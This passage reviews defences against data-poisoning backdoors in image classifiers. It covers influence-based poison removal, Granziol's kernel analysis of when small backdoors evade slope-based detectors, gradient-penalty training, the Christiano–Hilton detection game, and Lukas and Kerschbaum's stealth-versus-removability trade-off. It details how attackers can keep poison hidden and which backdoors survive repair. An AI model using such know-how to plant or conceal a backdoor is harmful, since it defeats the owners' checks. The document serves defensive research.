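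To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 neural networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of the dataset, and measured how including each training image affected the output for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, or 20% in one case. The table compares this method with four older defences over eight backdoor attacks. Activation clustering, SPECTRE and spectral signatures look for outliers in a network's internal representation, while inverse self-paced learning is based on the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones.

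| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11–76% |
| Activation clustering | −0.1 to 1.5 | 11–83% |
| SPECTRE (six attacks only) | −0.1 to 0.3 | 20–81% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.1 to 1.4 | 13–86% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 0.1 to 0.9 | 71–86% |
| Removing the strongest feature | 1.6 to 3.3 | 83–85% |

Only the new method worked against all eight attacks, and it also lowered clean accuracy the most. All the models were trained on poisoned data, but backdoors barely change clean accuracy, so most of the loss probably comes from deleting a tenth of the data.

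The assumption also failed once, in an attack with 5% poison. The networks were trained on half of CIFAR-10, which included about 1,250 poisoned images, and they already responded to the trigger so reliably that one more image made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and ranking the images by it separated poisoned from clean data little better than chance (AUC 0.61). Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99, but an owner would not know in advance which fraction to use.

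Training 100,000 models is more practical for simple classifiers. If a decision tree takes a hundredth of a second to train, training all of them takes about 17 minutes. But Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method only on neural networks, and it relies on each training example having a roughly additive effect on the output. That may not hold for a decision tree if a few examples can change its first split.

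### A trace in the trained model

A backdoor makes a model's output change sharply when the trigger appears, so an owner could look for changes in the input to which the model is unusually sensitive. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculates how visible this sensitivity is. The calculation uses kernel ridge regression, which scores a new input x by comparing it with every training example:

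f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights αᵢ, with a penalty λ that keeps the model from fitting the data too closely. Very wide neural networks can behave the same way, and Granziol uses the method to model them.

Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical examples at a point ζ, all with the label y. Let x₀ be an input that contains the trigger. The effect of the attack is the change in the score at x₀:

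effect = y k(x₀, ζ) × m / (c + k(ζ, ζ) m),

where c is λ times the number of training examples. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off.

The visible trace is the square of the slope of f at x₀. It is also one of the two parts that make up the curvature of the loss there, which a detector can measure. Granziol proves that

trace = R × effect²,

where R is the squared slope of the kernel at x₀ divided by the square of its value. Doubling a small effect makes the trace four times as large, so a weak attack is hard to see with any kernel. How hard depends on R.

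With a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, R stays roughly constant however close the poisoned examples are to x₀. With the exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), it is

R = r²/ℓ⁴,

where r is the distance between x₀ and the poison, and ℓ is the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar. As r approaches zero, so does R. A linear model is like a tilted board, which can only rise at one point if the whole board tilts. The exponential kernel can instead raise a hill over the poisoned examples, and the top of a hill is high but flat.

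The next table shows a hypothetical case with 40 poisoned examples, c = 10, y = 1 and ℓ = 1. In the linear model, x₀ and the poison are identical and have length 1.

| Model | Distance r | Effect | R | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

Suppose clean models have traces of up to 0.05, so a detector can only flag larger ones. In the linear model, the third poisoned example pushes the trace above 0.05, when the effect is only 0.23. In the exponential model with r = 0.1, the effect can never exceed 1 and the trace can never exceed 0.01, so the attack stays hidden however many examples the attacker adds. Granziol calls this range a "twilight zone" in the ICML 2026 summary of *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*.

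The proof assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster and that they, not the clean data, determine how the score and slope change at x₀. Genuine examples close to the trigger would weaken both assumptions. The calculation also omits the other part of the loss's curvature, which is the model's error multiplied by the curvature of f, and f does curve at the top of a hill. In the last row of the table, if the correct score were 0, this second part would be about −0.63, a hundred times the size of the trace. It is nearly the same in every direction, so a search for one unusually steep direction would miss it, though a different test might not. The result therefore limits detectors that look for steep slopes, but doesn't prove that no test of the model could work.

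### Experiments on the trace

Granziol could predict exactly how a backdoor changes the weights in linear regression. The weight on the trigger depends on how well the trigger predicts the errors of a model trained without it. Mislabelled images produce large errors, and the trigger appears on just those images, so it gets a large weight. Granziol tested this on MNIST with a small square in the corner of 10% of the training images. The predicted weights almost matched those from retraining, and the trigger was clearly visible in the weights for the target class.

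Granziol then trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and measured how closely the direction of greatest sensitivity matched the trigger, an L-shaped mark. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack became effective before the match became noticeable, so at some rates the backdoor worked but this test did not reveal it.

In some runs the trigger matched the second or third most sensitive direction better than the first, so an owner who checked only the first could have missed it. A real owner also doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and would have to recognise a suspicious pattern by eye. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image is harder for people to see than an L-shaped mark, but it seemed easier to find with this method. It left a grid pattern in the most sensitive direction even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

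The theory applies less directly to these networks than to linear regression. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, images with the trigger were 0.2 to 0.3 times as far from the target class's average as ordinary images were from their own class's average. Granziol takes this as evidence that poisoned and triggered images are near-copies of each other, as the theory requires. But these distances were measured in the network's last internal layer, not in the pixels. A small change in pixels can cause a large change in that layer, which would make the trace bigger than the distances suggest.

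Poisoning can't be detected from the slope of a decision tree's output. The output is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, whether or not the training data was poisoned.

### Making the model less sensitive

Even if the owner can't find the poison, training can weaken it. Granziol adds a penalty to the training objective,

average loss + (κ/2) × average squared slope of the loss,

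where a larger κ makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. For kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs, the model then reproduces each pattern in the training labels with a strength of

σ / (σ + λ + κω²),

where σ is the weight the kernel gives to the pattern and ω is how quickly the pattern varies from one input to another.

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the model without the penalty reproduces any such pattern at 91% of full strength. Adding the penalty with κ = 0.1 reduces this to 83% for a smooth pattern with ω = 1 and to 28% for a sharp one with ω = 5. A backdoor is usually a sharp pattern, because a small change to the input produces a different label. The difference between a 3 and an 8 written in similar handwriting is also a sharp pattern, so the penalty weakens it too.

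Granziol proves this loss in general for kernel ridge regression. The model's capacity to fit data, measured by its effective number of adjustable quantities, is

tr[K(K + λI + κG)⁻¹],

where K contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples and G measures how steeply those similarities change. Raising κ enlarges the matrix in the inner brackets, so its inverse and the total shrink. For linear models, the penalty amounts to more ordinary regularisation, which Cinà and colleagues had already linked to better resistance and slightly lower clean accuracy.

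The theorem is about how closely a model fits the training data. A looser fit doesn't always lower clean accuracy, and can raise it if the model was overfitted, so experiments are needed to tell whether the penalty lowers accuracy in practice. The table shows results for deep networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images at a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Passes through the data | Penalty κ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
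|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 90 | 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 450 | 10,000 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 450 | 30,000 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 450 | 100,000 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. The table includes no network trained without a penalty and none trained on clean data, so the defence could reduce clean accuracy by more than this. Granziol doesn't state which image collection these figures come from.

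With the strongest penalty, longer training recovered 3.9 of those points, but the attack success rate rose from 7% to 71%. Granziol concludes that long training, the penalty and altered images together can produce networks that are both accurate and robust. These figures give that conclusion little support. At an attack success rate of about 82%, longer training added 1.4 points of accuracy, and at about 71% it added none. Only one of the six networks resisted the attack, and it was the least accurate.

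### Checking each input as it arrives

The owner can also wait until someone presents the trigger, so that a detector has to judge one input instead of the whole dataset or model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker first chooses a classifier and the distribution of its inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker replaces the classifier with one that labels the trigger differently but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

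Detection is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could hide a backdoor too easily, much as Khaddaj and colleagues did with hats. The game also differs from data poisoning because the attacker alters the classifier directly, while someone who poisons data has to accept whatever classifier the learning algorithm produces from it.

With unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension d of the class of classifiers. This is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it is the number of features plus one. Up to a constant factor in the second term, the best possible detector is right with probability

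max(½, 1 − dε).

The proof guarantees that the detector is right with probability at least 1 − 15dε. A linear classifier with 10 yes-or-no features has d = 11, so the detector is right at least 95% of the time if the backdoor affects no more than 3 inputs in 10,000. With 784 features, the limit falls to about 4 in a million.

One detector uses the suspect classifier to label small random samples of inputs, trains new classifiers on them and takes their vote on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so the new classifiers learn the normal behaviour and outvote the suspect one. With this method, a trigger is easier to detect when it affects fewer inputs, which is the reverse of what happens when an owner monitors accuracy.

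This takes far too much computation in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that the detector can be fast whenever the class is easy to learn. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast detector does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all moderate-sized Boolean circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

Decision trees are on the easier side of this divide. If every feature is a fair coin flip, independent of the others, the defender only has to count the different features tested on the way to the input's leaf. An input that passes b such tests is in a leaf that a random input reaches with probability 2⁻ᵇ. For a tree with s leaves and a permitted error rate δ, the detector raises the alarm if

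2⁻ᵇ ≤ δ/s.

With 16 leaves and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 1/160, so the detector flags any input that has passed eight or more tests. The leaves below the threshold together receive at most 16 × 1/160 = 10% of ordinary inputs, which limits the false alarms.

The backdoor has to produce such a deep leaf. Suppose the trigger passes a tests in the original tree and b in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that shares both leaves with the trigger, and those inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total. The proof requires ε, the fraction of inputs on which the trees disagree, to be below δ²/s², or 1 in 25,600 here. For a random trigger, a is at most 7 at least 90% of the time, and b must then be at least 8 to keep the disagreement that small. Checking for such a leaf takes no longer than classifying the input and needs no examples, so it is faster than any way of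 learning the tree.

Depth in a decision tree is a poor guide to how rarely clean inputs reach a leaf, because real features are not coin flips. A tree can isolate the stamped MNIST images of Khan and Abusaqer with a single test, so the trigger's leaf may be very shallow. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar approach could work for other distributions, and a model's owner could measure directly how rarely clean inputs reach each leaf. But the owner would need trusted data, because in a training set with 5% stamped images, the leaf for bright corners is not rare. In a forest with one example per leaf, every leaf is rare, so checking for rare leaves would flag every input.

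Poisoning can also change a tree's first split and everything below it, so the poisoned tree may differ from the clean one on far more inputs than the proof allows. The result shows that trees are too simple to hide certain backdoors, but it isn't yet a working defence against poisoned data.

### What stealth costs the attacker

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that researchers have underestimated defences by testing detection and repair separately. An attacker who uses little poison is hard to detect, but the model's owner can remove the backdoor with little effort. Using more poison makes the backdoor harder to remove but also easier to detect.

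The test networks had 18 layers and were trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with and without a small picture of an apple as the backdoor trigger. The detector first repairs a copy of the suspect network, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. The table gives the detector's AUC for telling backdoored networks from clean ones.

| Data | Poisoned images | Labels of poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUC of detector |
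|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | Changed | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | Changed | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 750 | Correct | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | 100 | Changed | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | Changed | 93% | 0.96 |

Five poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 created a backdoor that worked more than two thirds of the time, and the detector did little better than guessing. Clean-label poison looks more innocent in the training data, but the attacker needed much more of it to reach a similar success rate, which made it slightly easier to detect in the model. Avoiding one kind of detection can therefore increase the risk of another. The ImageNet figures are less precise because they come from only three models per setting in each of three repetitions.

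To repair a network, Lukas and Kerschbaum trained it further on a few trusted images. They pushed its internal representations away from the old ones while keeping its weights close to their old values. They counted a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell to 5% or less, and stopped if clean accuracy fell by more than 2 points. With 500 trusted images, they removed all six of the published attacks they tried on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they needed about 31,000. Removing a backdoor made with 10 poisoned images lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point, and removing one made with 2,000 lowered it by nearly 2.

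That supports the trade-off, but the difference is only about a point. On CIFAR-10, detectability hardly increased once the attack success rate was close to 100%. An attacker could add more poison to make the backdoor last without making it much easier to detect in the trained network, though 2,000 poisoned images are easier to find in the data than 20.

Some attacks were more likely to survive repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed one that splits its trigger into several parts. It still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but their detector found it easily. Another attack still worked at least 75% of the time after repair and was harder to detect, with a detection AUC of 0.66 or less, but that attacker controlled the whole training process, not just some of the data. Backdoors in CLIP, a much larger network that links images and text, were easy to detect but hard to remove, and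 a full repair sometimes lowered accuracy by 8 points.

The owner benefits from the attacker's weakness only by repairing the network before finding any evidence of an attack. Clean accuracy then falls by 1 or 2 points. Nearly all of that loss must come from the repair, because undefended networks on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 95.3% without a backdoor and 95.2% with one.

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested only neural networks, and the trade-off may not hold for simple classifiers. In Alparslan's experiments, a single mislabelled copy changed nearly every targeted prediction of a random forest with one example per leaf, so the attacker lost almost no effectiveness by using so little poison. The owner of a random forest also can't adjust its weights with a few hundred trusted images, and has to find the bad row or retrain on data without it.
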